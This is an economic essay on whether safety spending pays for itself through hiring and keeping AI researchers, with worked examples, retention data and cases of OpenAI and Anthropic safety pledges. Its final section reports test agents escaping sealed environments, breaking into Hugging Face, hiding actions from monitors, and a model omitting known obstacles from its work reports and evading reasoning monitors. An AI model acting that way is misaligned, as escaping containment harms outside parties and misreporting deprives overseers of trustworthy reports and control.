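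*The hidden costs of corporate social responsibility* (Briscese, Feltovich and Slonim, 2021) reports a less encouraging result from an experiment in which some participants played firms, which set wages and donations to charity, and others played workers. When workers could choose their firm, they almost always chose the one with the highest wage, and donations affected their choice only when wage offers were similar. Workers also put in more effort for higher pay but not for larger donations, and firms tended to recover the cost of their donations by paying lower wages.

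The participants were playing a game for small sums, and a gift to charity is a weak substitute for work that might prevent a disaster. The result is still a useful corrective to Burbano's experiments, in which each worker considered only one employer, because AI researchers with several offers are more like the workers in the game. If most of these researchers consider safety only when offers are otherwise equal, developers will save little on pay across a whole workforce, even if a few people would accept much lower pay.

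### The talent return in figures

A simple formula combines the savings on pay and on departures:

T = N·w·d + N·q·R

T is the yearly talent return, N the number of staff, w their average pay and d the pay discount as a share of pay. The safety work lowers the quit rate by q. R is the cost of replacing someone who leaves, including the recruiter's fee, any signing bonus and the months of delay while the new person learns the project.

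Take an invented developer with 1,000 staff who earn $1 million each on average. Its safety work allows it to pay 3% less than it otherwise would, and cuts the quit rate by 4 percentage points, from 12% to 8%. Replacing each person costs $2 million. The developer saves

1,000 × $1 million × 0.03 = $30 million

on pay and

1,000 × 0.04 × $2 million = $80 million

on departures, so the talent return is $110 million a year.

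Suppose that the developer spends $150 million a year on unpaid safety work and earns $60 million a year from its reputation for safety. Adding the $110 million return from hiring and keeping staff brings the total to $170 million, which is $20 million more than the cost. The reputational return could fall by a third, to $40 million, before the programme began to lose money. As with the data-entry firm, the result depends on the number of staff. At $110,000 for each employee, the developer needs about 820 staff to cover the cost with a $60 million reputational return, and about 1,360 with none.

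The $110 million is an upper bound on the savings from lower pay and fewer departures, because a developer that lowers pay gives up some of the improvement in retention. Rice and Schiller cite research that finds a 1% pay cut raises departures by 2% to 5%. A 3% cut would raise the quit rate from 8% to between about 8.5% and 9.2%, and the extra departures would cost between $10 million and $24 million.

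The same research suggests the invented figures are generous. Cutting departures by a third would normally take a pay rise of 7% to 17%, so the example assumes staff value the safety work very highly. If they valued it at only 3% of their pay, it would cut the quit rate by 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, and a 3% pay cut would cancel that gain. The developer could then save $30 million on pay or keep more staff, but not both.

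The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions. All amounts are in millions of dollars a year. The last column gives the reputational return the developer needs to cover its $150 million programme.

| Assumption | Saved on pay | Saved on departures | Talent return | Reputational return needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base case | 30 | 80 | 110 | 40 |
| Each 1% off pay raises departures by 2% | 30 | 70 | 100 | 50 |
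| Each 1% off pay raises departures by 5% | 30 | 56 | 86 | 64 |
| No pay discount | 0 | 80 | 80 | 70 |
| Quit rate falls by 1 point instead of 4 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 100 |

With a reputational return of $60 million, the programme pays for itself only in the first two rows. In the last row, which uses roughly the effect Rice and Schiller found for charitable giving, it loses $40 million a year. Staff at an AI developer may well care more about AI safety than the average employee cares about a donation to Haiti. But a 4-point cut across the whole workforce would match, in proportion, the largest effect Bode and colleagues found among consultants who did the charitable projects themselves.

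The formula also leaves out the benefits of better applicants and harder work. If safety work made each employee even 1% more productive, that would be worth at least another $10 million a year. Nor does the formula subtract the loss of people who go elsewhere because they find the developer too cautious. The replacement cost matters as much as the quit rate, and it varies widely. Losing a junior recruiter costs far less than $2 million, but losing the only person who understands how a training run works could cost far more. A developer whose safety work keeps a few people who are that hard to replace may earn most of its talent return from them.

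### Why a small programme may keep most of the benefit

How large a profit-seeking developer's safety programme should be depends on the return on the last dollar spent, not on whether the whole programme covers its cost. Suppose the invented developer's $150 million programme has three equal parts: a respected safety team whose work every employee knows about, outside testing and published research, and long internal studies that few people ever hear of. The table divides the base-case returns among them, again with invented figures in millions of dollars a year.

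| Part of the programme | Cost | Talent return | Reputational return | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well-known safety team | 50 | 75 | 30 | 55 |
| Outside testing and published research | 50 | 25 | 30 | 5 |
| Long internal studies | 50 | 10 | 0 | −40 |
| Whole programme | 150 | 110 | 60 | 20 |

The whole programme makes a profit of $20 million, but the developer could raise that to $60 million by dropping the internal studies, and would still keep $100 million of the $110 million talent return. It would need a reason other than profit to continue the studies, such as its founders' convictions. The outside testing is barely profitable, so if the reputational return fell by more than a sixth, the developer would drop that too. It would then spend a third of the original amount, even though the full programme would not lose money unless the reputational return fell by more than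 a third.

The developer would keep funding the safety team even if the reputational return disappeared, because the team's return in hiring and keeping staff alone exceeds its cost. Staff concern can thus protect some safety work very reliably and the rest hardly at all. The unprotected work may matter more to the public, since this calculation does not depend on how much harm the work prevents.

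There is some evidence that small efforts can have large effects on staff without heavy spending. A few sentences about the start-up's intentions lowered bids on Elance, and the bank's social project lasted one day. Companies that gave to disaster relief kept more of their staff without changing their own products.

Token safety efforts are less likely to satisfy AI researchers, who can see what resources the safety team gets. If they decide that the programme exists mainly to keep them happy, Cassar and Meier's argument suggests that it could do more harm than good. But the cheapest programme that keeps the staff may still be much smaller than one that deals with the risks, especially where the extra work needed is dull, slow or invisible to colleagues.

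## How competition for AI researchers changes that value

Safety work that helps a developer keep its staff is worth more when those staff are expensive to replace. Rivals' offers have made AI researchers very expensive, which should raise that value. But a researcher who would give up $30,000 a year to work for a developer that does safety work may still leave for an offer of $50 million. And a researcher who dislikes her employer's conduct gains little by leaving unless another employer behaves better.

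### A few people and very large offers

The most extreme offers go to a small group. Anthropic had more than 600 vacancies in the autumn of 2026, but only just over 60 were in AI research and engineering, according to UA.News' *Anthropic asks candidates about shares falling to zero*. Another 50 were in safety and about 120 in sales.

Reported top offers rose about tenfold in a year. In May 2024, Lazzaro put the largest pay packages at $10 million. *L'introduction en bourse d'Anthropic ferait de nombreux employés des millionnaires* reports that Meta offered signing bonuses of up to $100 million in 2025, and that OpenAI responded with a $1.5 million bonus to persuade its AI specialists to stay.

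Meta also approached several Anthropic employees with offers worth tens of millions of dollars, according to Eastern Eye's *Why Dario Amodei went from leaving OpenAI over principles*. Amodei refused to match them. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that he thought it unfair to pay one engineer ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague because Mark Zuckerberg had happened to pick that engineer. At least two engineers reportedly left for Meta. Amodei said that others would not even talk to Zuckerberg, and that Zuckerberg was trying to buy "alignment with the mission".

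OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly boasted that none of his best people had accepted Meta's offers. OpenAI had a weaker reputation for safety than Anthropic, so either researchers stay loyal for several reasons or chief executives play down their losses.

Anthropic's staff held shares that could make up for some of the pay they gave up by turning down tens of millions of dollars, which otherwise seems a discount far above the 3% in the earlier example. The company was worth $61.5 billion in March 2025, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. In November 2026 it sold shares to the public at $83 each, which could value it at around $1.5 trillion, or 24 times as much, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. New shares diluted each holder's gain, and nobody could have been sure of that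 gain in 2025. Still, anyone who expected even a modest part of the growth had a financial reason to stay as well as a moral one.

Neither high pay nor a safety mission keeps every employee. Several of Meta's expensive recruits left soon after joining, according to Exame's *Entrar na Anthropic virou passaporte para o clube dos milionários* (2026). Safe Superintelligence, a start-up led by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, lost its chief executive to Meta.

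In 2026, pay is high even for employees who are not stars. Anthropic's base salaries for staff software engineers, a senior grade, run from $350,000 to $850,000, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*. Employees also receive shares. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that the company's share-based pay was $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $286 million a year earlier. At that rate, share-based pay would average about $830,000 a year for each of the 5,300 employees Anthropic had in September.

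That figure leaves out restricted stock units, which are shares promised to staff who stay long enough. Anthropic expects to record another $23.7 billion in expenses for these over an average of 2.1 years. Spread evenly, this would add roughly $2.1 million a year for each employee. These are accounting charges, not take-home pay, and the average hides differences in pay between, for example, recruiters and the people who design training runs. But they suggest that the average pay of $1 million in the earlier example is now on the low side for a company like Anthropic.

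### What the retention figures leave open

The most widely quoted data on staff retention come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm, which published them in May 2025. TechRepublic reports that SignalFire counted how many people hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still at the same company two years later. The last column converts these figures into a yearly quit rate, assuming the same share of staff left each year.

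| Developer | Still employed after two years | Implied quit rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 80% | 10.6% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 11.7% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18.1% |
| Meta | 64% | 20.0% |

Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind is only about one percentage point a year. Its lead over OpenAI is more than seven points, so if safety work explained that whole gap, the four-point reduction in the earlier example would be too small. But OpenAI differed from Anthropic in many other ways, including a boardroom crisis in which it briefly lost its chief executive. The figures also date from when Anthropic was much smaller than it is now. They cover people who joined by early 2023, and the company still had only about 940 employees at the end of 2024.

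SignalFire also found that engineers' moves from OpenAI to Anthropic were eight times as likely as moves in the opposite direction, and that the ratio between Google DeepMind and Anthropic was almost 11 to one in Anthropic's favour. Its researchers expected some of this imbalance because Anthropic was the fashionable start-up and DeepMind had a larger and longer-serving team. A difference in size alone can produce such an imbalance. If a developer with 4,000 staff and one with 1,000 each lose 2% of their staff to the other every year, 80 people leave the larger company and 20 leave the smaller one. That is a ratio of four to one, even though staff at both companies are equally likely to move. If SignalFire's ratios compare numbers of people rather than rates, they partly reflect the companies' sizes.

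The flow is still striking and worth following up, but it doesn't show why people moved. An engineer who joined Anthropic in 2024 might have admired its safety research, liked its models, followed a friend or correctly expected its shares to rise sharply.

The rising value of Anthropic's shares is a strong rival explanation for its low quit rate in 2026 too. Andrew Benson, who runs Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, told CNN that very few people had left Anthropic and that the prospect of missing the rise in its shares had discouraged departures, according to Antena 3's *Aproape toți angajații Anthropic sunt acum milionari*. Comparing colleagues in similar jobs could separate the two explanations, if some already own most of their shares outright and others must stay to earn them. If the mission keeps people, both groups should leave at about the same rate.

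### Whether researchers move for safety

Lazzaro claimed in 2024 that a safety record might help developers attract talent, relying mainly on Jan Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic. Later moves by safety specialists fit the claim. Andrea Vallone, who founded OpenAI's model policy team, left the company after three years to join Anthropic's alignment team, where she reports to Leike (The Decoder, *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*). In July 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its top safety and policy executives would leave. Several former OpenAI staff had already gone to Anthropic (Chang, 2026, *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*).

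That account does not give Vallone's reasons. At OpenAI she worked on how a chatbot should respond to users who are emotionally dependent on it or in distress, a subject that had led to lawsuits and Senate hearings. She might have wanted a more careful employer, a different research problem or a job under less scrutiny. Safety researchers also like to work with other good safety researchers, so once a few work at one company, others have a professional reason to follow.

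Vallone and Leike are both safety researchers, so the claim still needs testing on people who make models more capable. Google lost two famous scientists in July 2026. Exame reports that Noam Shazeer joined OpenAI and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, joined Anthropic. Lilian Weng left the start-up Thinking Machines, saying that her role as a co-founder was harming her health, and reportedly returned to OpenAI to work on AI that helps build its own successors.

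Three people are too few to prove much, but their cases don't suggest that the safest employer wins the competition for researchers. The researchers in Exame's account mention access to computing power, influence over what a developer builds and freedom to follow their own technical approach. Ideological differences and status matter as much as salary. Some of that ideology is surely about safety, but it also includes the belief that powerful AI should arrive soon.

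The 2024 claim holds up fairly well for safety specialists but remains unproven for everyone else. TechRepublic's account suggests a reasonable middle position, that mission and values often decide where younger researchers work once salary offers are similar. Similarly, in the experiment by Briscese and colleagues, donations affected workers' choices only when wages were close.

A survey could narrow the uncertainty by making researchers choose between job offers that differ in pay, computing power and safety record, as Zou did with subscriptions to AI assistants. Asking them whether safety matters would be less useful, because most would probably say yes when they give up nothing by doing so. Suppose half of them preferred $1 million at a developer with a well-funded safety team to $1.05 million at one without. The median researcher would then accept about 5% less pay to work at the developer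 with the safety team. It would also matter whether the researchers who are hardest to replace were among those who chose the safety team.

Anthropic conducts a rough survey of this kind in its job interviews. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Amodei worried about employees joining for the wrong reasons. Interviewers have reportedly asked some candidates how they would feel if a safety decision made the company's stock collapse. One candidate wrote anonymously that they had admitted they would be unhappy, and that the interviewer did not seem to like the answer. Accounts conflict on how common the question is. Outlook Business' *Anthropic’s ‘Mission Vs Profit’ Test* says that two former employees disputed that it was part of the interview process, while other reports say only that interviewers did not ask it while those employees were there.

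It is hard to learn much from this question because candidates can guess the right answer. Some pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching, which makes sense when a better offer might add $200,000 to their salary. If the anonymous account is typical, the question may screen out candidates who admit they like money and let through others who like it more but lie about it.

Anthropic's pay policy limits what it could gain even from a perfect filter. Mint's *Mission vs profit at Anthropic* reports that the company's offers are standard and non-negotiable. It therefore saves on pay only if a lower standard rate still fills every post, which gets harder as it grows. But the policy helps explain how Anthropic could refuse to join the bidding in 2025 without seeming to punish loyalty.

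### Shares and the freedom to leave

Anthropic says in its prospectus that competition for qualified employees is "exceptionally intense" and has recently become much fiercer, especially in the San Francisco Bay Area. Boston 25 News reports that the company also lists failure to keep key staff as a risk. Almost every technology company gives investors that warning, so the figures on shares are more informative.

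Employees earn, or "vest", most of Anthropic's restricted stock units over four years of service. Many also hold options, which let them buy shares at an old, low price. According to VCCircle's *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, option holders had paper gains of $119 billion on 30 September, of which about $73 billion had vested. The unvested $46 billion averages about $8.7 million per employee, but it is spread very unevenly, because people who joined by 2023 can typically buy shares for 52 cents.

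Staff who leave normally give up their unvested shares. A rival can make up for that loss with a signing bonus, but better safety work alone rarely could. An engineer who values her employer's safety work at $30,000 a year will not give up $500,000 of unvested shares because the developer has cut that work. She may well leave two years later, when she has less to lose. Fast-rising shares therefore keep quit rates low and make them less sensitive to safety work. A developer might cut its safety budget, see hardly anyone leave and conclude, perhaps wrongly, that its staff did not care about safety.

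Unlike vesting, which determines what an employee loses by leaving, the rules on selling shares determine when she can afford to leave. They don't force anyone to stay. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and can sell a further 35% after Anthropic publishes its 2026 annual results. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* says that the staged limits also cover certain former employees. After that, most staff must fix the amount, price and date of each sale at least 30 days ahead, or 60 days for many of them. The schedule in Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* runs well into 2027.

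Anthropic had let staff sell shares before. In 2025 it allowed people with at least two years' service to sell up to 20% of their shares, with a limit of $2 million per person. In April 2026 it arranged a larger sale, worth about $4.66 billion, at $25.91 a share. Anyone who sold then got less than a third of November's price.

Hill estimates that about 5,100 of the 5,300 employees now have stakes worth more than $1 million. Sacra, another research firm, uses a slightly lower valuation and estimates that roughly 2,800 current and former employees have at least that much vested. VCCircle warns that these figures come from models and are unverified. On either estimate, many people at one developer can soon afford to take a lower-paid job or stop working.

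Wealth of this kind could make staff more willing to insist on safety. A researcher with $10 million in shares could sell $1 million of them on the first day and keep $9 million. She would no longer need her salary, so she could more easily threaten to resign. But if a delayed release cut the share price by 10%, she would lose $900,000, thirty times what the engineer in the earlier example would give up each year for a careful employer. Until she sells the rest, she has an investor's reasons to dislike expensive caution. The interview question about a collapsing stock price seems aimed at this conflict.

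Shares also give staff some say in how Anthropic is run. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust that elects most of the board. Employees who sell to outsiders give up their share of that power. The people most likely to keep voting may therefore be those who expect the share price to rise most, who are not necessarily those most worried about AI.

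### Recalculating the talent return

The hypothetical developer had 1,000 staff paid an average of $1 million, and its safety work saved it $30 million a year on pay and $80 million on departures, or $110 million in total. The table shows how that total changes under different conditions. Amounts are in millions of dollars a year, and the last column shows the reputational return the developer needs to cover a $150 million safety programme.

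| Conditions | Saved on pay | Saved on departures | Talent return | Reputational return needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base case | 30 | 80 | 110 | 40 |
| Pay and replacement cost double | 60 | 160 | 220 | 0 |
| Both double, and staff care less about safety | 20 | 40 | 60 | 90 |
| Automation leaves 300 staff | 9 | 24 | 33 | 117 |
| 300 staff, and pay and replacement cost double | 18 | 48 | 66 | 84 |
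| 300 staff, both double, and staff care less | 6 | 12 | 18 | 132 |

In the rows where staff care less, the pay discount falls from 3% to 1%, and the safety work reduces the quit rate by one percentage point instead of four.

Competition therefore raises the talent return only if staff still care about safety when they are paid more. In this example, the return stays at $110 million if pay and replacement cost double while the discount falls to 1.5% and the reduction in quits falls to two percentage points. If concern for safety falls further than that, a more competitive market makes safety work less profitable.

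Higher pay need not make an engineer care less about working for a careful employer. Economists often assume that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so an extra dollar adds half as much satisfaction at $2 million as at $1 million. Under that assumption, an engineer who would give up $30,000 for a careful employer at the lower salary would give up $60,000 at the higher one, and her discount would stay at 3%. If she would give up only $30,000 at either salary, her discount would fall to 1.5% at the higher one, but the developer would still save $30,000.

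The larger danger is that high pay changes who applies. Suppose the four-point reduction in quits comes entirely from 200 committed people among the 1,000 staff. If recruits who mainly want the money gradually replace 150 of them, the reduction shrinks to one point, even though nobody has changed their mind. Anthropic's workforce grew from about 940 to 5,300 in 21 months, so at least four in five of its employees joined after the end of 2024, when the shares were already becoming well known. Amodei's reported worry about new recruits suggests he sees the same danger.

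The table also overstates the profit in the second row, because safety researchers get pay rises too. If salaries make up half of the $150 million programme, doubling pay raises its cost to $225 million. The $220 million talent return would fall just short of covering that, but the unchanged reputational return of $60 million would leave the developer with a $55 million profit on the programme. If staff also cared less about safety, the developer would lose $105 million and have a strong reason to cut the programme.

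### Where dissatisfied staff could go

The base case takes for granted that some people would leave if the developer dropped its safety work. Whether they would depends on their outside option, the best job they could take on leaving. Suppose an engineer values her employer's safety work at $30,000 a year, and moving would cost her the equivalent of $10,000 a year after any help from the new employer. She leaves if

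(w₂ + s₂) − (w₁ + s₁) > m

where w₁ is her present pay and s₁ the value she places on her present employer's safety work. The corresponding figures at the best alternative are w₂ and s₂, and m is the cost of moving. To keep the arithmetic simple, both jobs pay the same.

If her employer stops the work while a rival that still does it is hiring, moving is worth $30,000 to her and costs her $10,000, so she leaves. To keep her, her employer would have to restore the work or pay her at least $20,000 more. If no rival does such work, moving gains her nothing, so she stays even if she is angry, and her employer saves the money without losing anyone.

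Suppose that all developers start out equally careful. If only one cuts its safety spending, it loses an engineer who values safety, because she would prefer to work for any of its rivals. But if they all cut in the same year, she gains nothing by moving. Competition for staff can therefore help maintain a common standard, but it can't stop developers from abandoning that standard together.

If the public lost interest in AI risk, safety spending would do less for every developer's reputation, and all of them would be tempted to save money by cutting it at about the same time, even without coordinating. The developer with the fewest safety-motivated staff would probably cut first, since it has the least to lose. Such staff at other developers would then have one fewer careful employer to go to, so the next developer to cut would lose slightly fewer of them. Staff pressure is therefore likely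 to be weakest when it is most needed to make up for the fading reputational incentive.

The safer rival also needs enough vacancies for the staff who want to leave. Anthropic's 50 or so vacancies in safety and 60 in research could absorb a dissatisfied team from OpenAI or Google, but not a whole department. If a developer's staff know that only the best of them would get an offer, the rest have less reason to speak up.

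A rival must also be believably safer, and Anthropic's reputation for safety is under some strain. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an acrimonious split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. If worried engineers elsewhere decided that Anthropic was much like their own employer, they would lose their best outside option. Other developers could then spend less on safety and lose fewer people than they would now, even though their own conduct and pay had not changed.

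A threat to leave for a job outside the industry is weaker because those jobs usually pay far less. Lazzaro suggested in 2024 that the US government, which could not match private salaries, might recruit AI experts by appealing to their wish to do right by humanity. An engineer with a mortgage in San Francisco might find the lower pay hard to accept. After the share sale, many at Anthropic could easily afford to take such a job, or one at a university or a charity. Their power over the company would then depend less on whether any rival was safer.

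### When worried staff gather at one developer

If safety-motivated researchers keep moving to the most careful developer, the others will have fewer employees who object. Suppose four developers each employ 1,000 people, 200 of whom are safety-motivated. If a developer drops its safety work, a fifth of those 200 leave within a year, and each costs $2 million to replace. Each developer would therefore avoid 40 departures and save $80 million by keeping its safety work, the same saving as in the base case.

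Then 150 of the 200 safety-motivated staff at each of three developers move to the fourth. Each of those three would now lose only $20 million by dropping its safety work, while the fourth, with 650 such staff, would lose $260 million. The combined loss if all four did so would still be $320 million, but most of the pressure to maintain safety work now falls on the company that least needed that pressure.

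Even that pressure may be weaker than it seems. Once the researchers who worry about safety have gathered at the most careful developer, they have no more careful one to move to. That developer could cut its safety work until it was only slightly more careful than the next best, and still lose few of them to rivals. The safety work then depends on the founders' convictions, or on the willingness of staff to leave the industry altogether.

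The staff might not even object. The Week's press round-up *Anthropic* cites a former employee's view in the *Washington Post* that many colleagues think it "responsible" for the firm "to acquire more power", because they believe they are building AI for everyone's benefit. People who think this way care about safety and might choose Anthropic over a better-paid offer for that reason, but they might also accept less testing if it kept a less careful company from getting ahead. A developer with safety-minded staff can therefore still feel little pressure from them to spend more on safety.

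Concentrating researchers at one company has advantages. A large team can attempt research that four small teams at different companies could not, and other developers can copy published results cheaply. Worried staff elsewhere can also threaten to join a careful company only if one exists and is hiring.

Concentrating safety-motivated researchers at one company probably helps if the main need is better safety methods, but it does harm if the main need is to stop the least careful developer from causing an accident, because critics leave the company where they would be most useful. The SignalFire figures show that many engineers moved to Anthropic, but not how many were motivated by safety, and the company's rapid growth has mixed those who were with thousands of people who joined for other reasons.

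### When AI does part of the research

Automation could weaken employees' leverage by reducing the number of staff a developer needs. Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to the company's prospectus, as reported in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Mowshowitz considers self-improving AI the core of Anthropic's business plan and says the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

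Exame reports that some researchers fear their bargaining power will shrink as AI takes over part of the work of building new models, and they want financial security before that happens. A researcher who expects only three more years of very high pay has a good reason to take the highest offer now and put off concerns about safety. Expecting automation could therefore make staff care less about an employer's conduct well before anyone loses a job.

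So far, though, automation has not reduced Anthropic's need for people. Its workforce grew more than fivefold while its engineers were handing most of their coding over to AI. Lines of code are a poor measure of research. Producing 45 times as much code does not bring a better model 45 times closer, and some of the extra code may exist because it has become so easy to write. Anthropic also chose these figures to impress investors.

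The opposite view is that the remaining experts become more valuable. When machines do most of a job, the parts they can't do limit how much gets done. For example, if AI can run a thousand experiments a week, someone good at choosing which ones to run affects far more work than before, and losing that person does more damage. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, so each person already accounts for more of the business.

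In the recalculated example, cutting the workforce to 300 reduced the talent return to $33 million. Pay and replacement cost would have to rise to about 3.3 times their original level to bring it back to $110 million. If they rose as fast as Anthropic's revenue per employee, to about 4.7 times their original level, the talent return would reach roughly $156 million. There is no particular reason to expect such a rise, because much of that revenue reflects demand for AI and the supply of computing power rather than the scarcity of staff.

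Which tasks remain for human researchers matters as much as how many. CBS News reports Anthropic's warning that models that help build their successors could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models may arrive too fast for the company to evaluate them properly. People who can find such flaws would then be among the last employees a careful developer could do without. A less careful developer might hand the checking to AI as well, and its safety researchers would then lose their bargaining power along with everyone else.

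As AI takes over more tasks, the experts who do the rest probably become more valuable for a while, then less valuable as AI takes over their tasks too. Staff pressure may therefore be strongest during a few years when developers depend on a shrinking group of people they can't yet replace.

A developer can also negotiate more easily with each member of a small group. It can't do this with 1,000 safety-motivated engineers, so it runs a safety programme that all of them can see. If it depends on 30 people, it can ask each one what it would take to stay. Some will ask for computing power for safety tests, and others for $20 million more in pay.

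## Whether developers kept safety promises that became costly

OpenAI and Anthropic each made an expensive safety promise in 2023, and neither kept it in its original form. Yet in 2026 both companies paused some of their training, and OpenAI withheld a new model that it had planned to sell. Comparing these cases helps show which motives still lead companies to act on safety when it becomes expensive.

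### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI formed its Superalignment team to find, within four years, a way to control AI much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured, to be used over the four years. Few safety promises include a number, so this one was unusually easy to check, at least for people inside the company.

Keeping the pledge meant diverting chips from serving ChatGPT's customers or training new models at a time when every developer was short of chips. The burden would have shrunk quickly as OpenAI grew, though, because the pledge was fixed at a fifth of the company's 2023 computing power. If that computing power had tripled every year (a hypothetical rate), the pledged amount would have been under 7% of the total after one year and about 2% after two.

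In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. The pledge set no yearly amounts, so OpenAI could have been planning to provide most of the computing power later. But it closed the team that month, with more than three years of the pledge left, after Jan Leike and the team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, departed. OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work into the rest of its research. It does not appear to have published figures showing whether other safety researchers received the remaining computing power.

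OpenAI probably earned most of the credit for pledging chips to its safety team on the day it announced the pledge. Outsiders couldn't see how the company divided its chips, so handing over the promised ones would have added little to its reputation, and keeping them did it little harm until insiders talked. The team's researchers could see the shortfall all along but still didn't get the chips.

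### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a potentially much more expensive promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It said it would stop training more capable models if it could not put in place the safeguards their abilities required. The policy allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, but not for ordinary competition.

Anthropic dropped this promise in a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic instead promised to publish its safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping alone would not help anyone while rivals kept going.

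Kaplan's argument is serious. If a careful developer stops and a careless one takes its customers, the public may be no safer, and the careful developer loses the frontier models it needs for its research. But any developer can make this argument at any time, even one that only wants revenue. The original promise was valuable because it did not depend on what managers would think when stopping was most expensive.

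No public evidence suggests that Anthropic was about to have to pause, but it could still roughly estimate the cost of doing so. If a pause had cost it 10% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, a share chosen only for illustration, it would have lost about $1.6 billion. Falling behind permanently would have cost far more.

Three days after the rewrite took effect, the Trump administration moved against Anthropic for refusing to lift its limits on military use. In one week, the company gave up a safety promise and stood by a principle that put a $200 million contract at risk. Anthropic could do without the contract but might not have survived a long pause while its rivals carried on, which may explain the difference.

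A new California law may also have made the old promise less attractive. Since January 2026, it has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A company that left an unconditional promise in its framework could now face a legal penalty for breaking it, rather than only embarrassment. Anthropic did not give this as its reason. But the law does not require the framework to be demanding, so any developer has a motive to promise less.

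### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's costly restraint in 2026 came after a security failure. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI's account, *Path to Astra*, describes a two-week pause in the training that prepares models for release. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

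A second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and lasted 11 days. OpenAI stopped both training its most advanced models and running them internally, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found unknown flaws in software OpenAI used and mistakes in how it had set up its services, and some of these let them reach the internet.

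OpenAI restarted training on 1 October with internet access barred. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had by then told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It also reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups, had found in an earlier review that agents could have kept hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the groups that it had fixed every flaw in its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified this.

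The September pause lasted eleven days, or 3% of a year, so it was expensive mainly if a rival used the time to get ahead. It probably also saved money, because fixing the flaws later might have required a longer stop. In the meantime, a developer whose agents can escape its research systems risks further break-ins, more angry victims and the loss of its own secrets.

### The model OpenAI did not release

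OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update of its best model, in October. On 28 September it confirmed that the model would not come out because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company said the model was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised, or at telling them what kind of work it had done.

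By shelving the update, OpenAI lost whatever extra sales it would have brought, but customers could still buy GPT-6 Astra. The gap before the next release was also short. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, days before Anthropic's shares began trading.

It is unclear how far GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 had missed. OpenAI's safety report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, compares GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale. The two did about equally well on most tests of whether a model does what people intend. But GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which is close to one of OpenAI's two reasons for withholding GPT-6.1. It was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.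 The quoted results do not compare GPT-6.2 with GPT-6.1, so GPT-6.2 may still be a clear improvement.

A business customer who gives an AI agent access to company files wants it to do only what it was told and to report honestly. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to withhold a model that did both badly, and some of the cost of withholding it should be counted with the safety work that customers pay for. A developer that cared only about sales might have done the same if it expected complaints to outweigh the extra revenue from releasing it.

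### Anthropic's delays and transfers

After its models got into outsiders' systems, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training exercises for several weeks and moved about 150 engineers, nearly 3% of its workforce, to work on security, reliability and privacy. If each engineer were paid $1 million a year, their pay would total $150 million a year, not counting the value of the products they might otherwise have built.

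Only part of that sum goes to safety work that customers don't pay for. Customers pay for most reliability and privacy work because they want a service that stays online and keeps their data private. Security work is harder to classify, because the same security measure can protect a customer's records, Anthropic's trade secrets and the public.

The one-month delay to a new model's initial training that Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus has the same mix of purposes, and protecting trade secrets alone might justify it.

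By late November, neither developer had decided how much further to go. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that more than two dozen people with knowledge of the discussions told Axios about debates over keeping future models inside the companies or no longer training more advanced ones. Employees said unreleased models were more capable and harder to control. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a limit on the most powerful systems until there were reliable ways to control them. Neither company announced a general halt.

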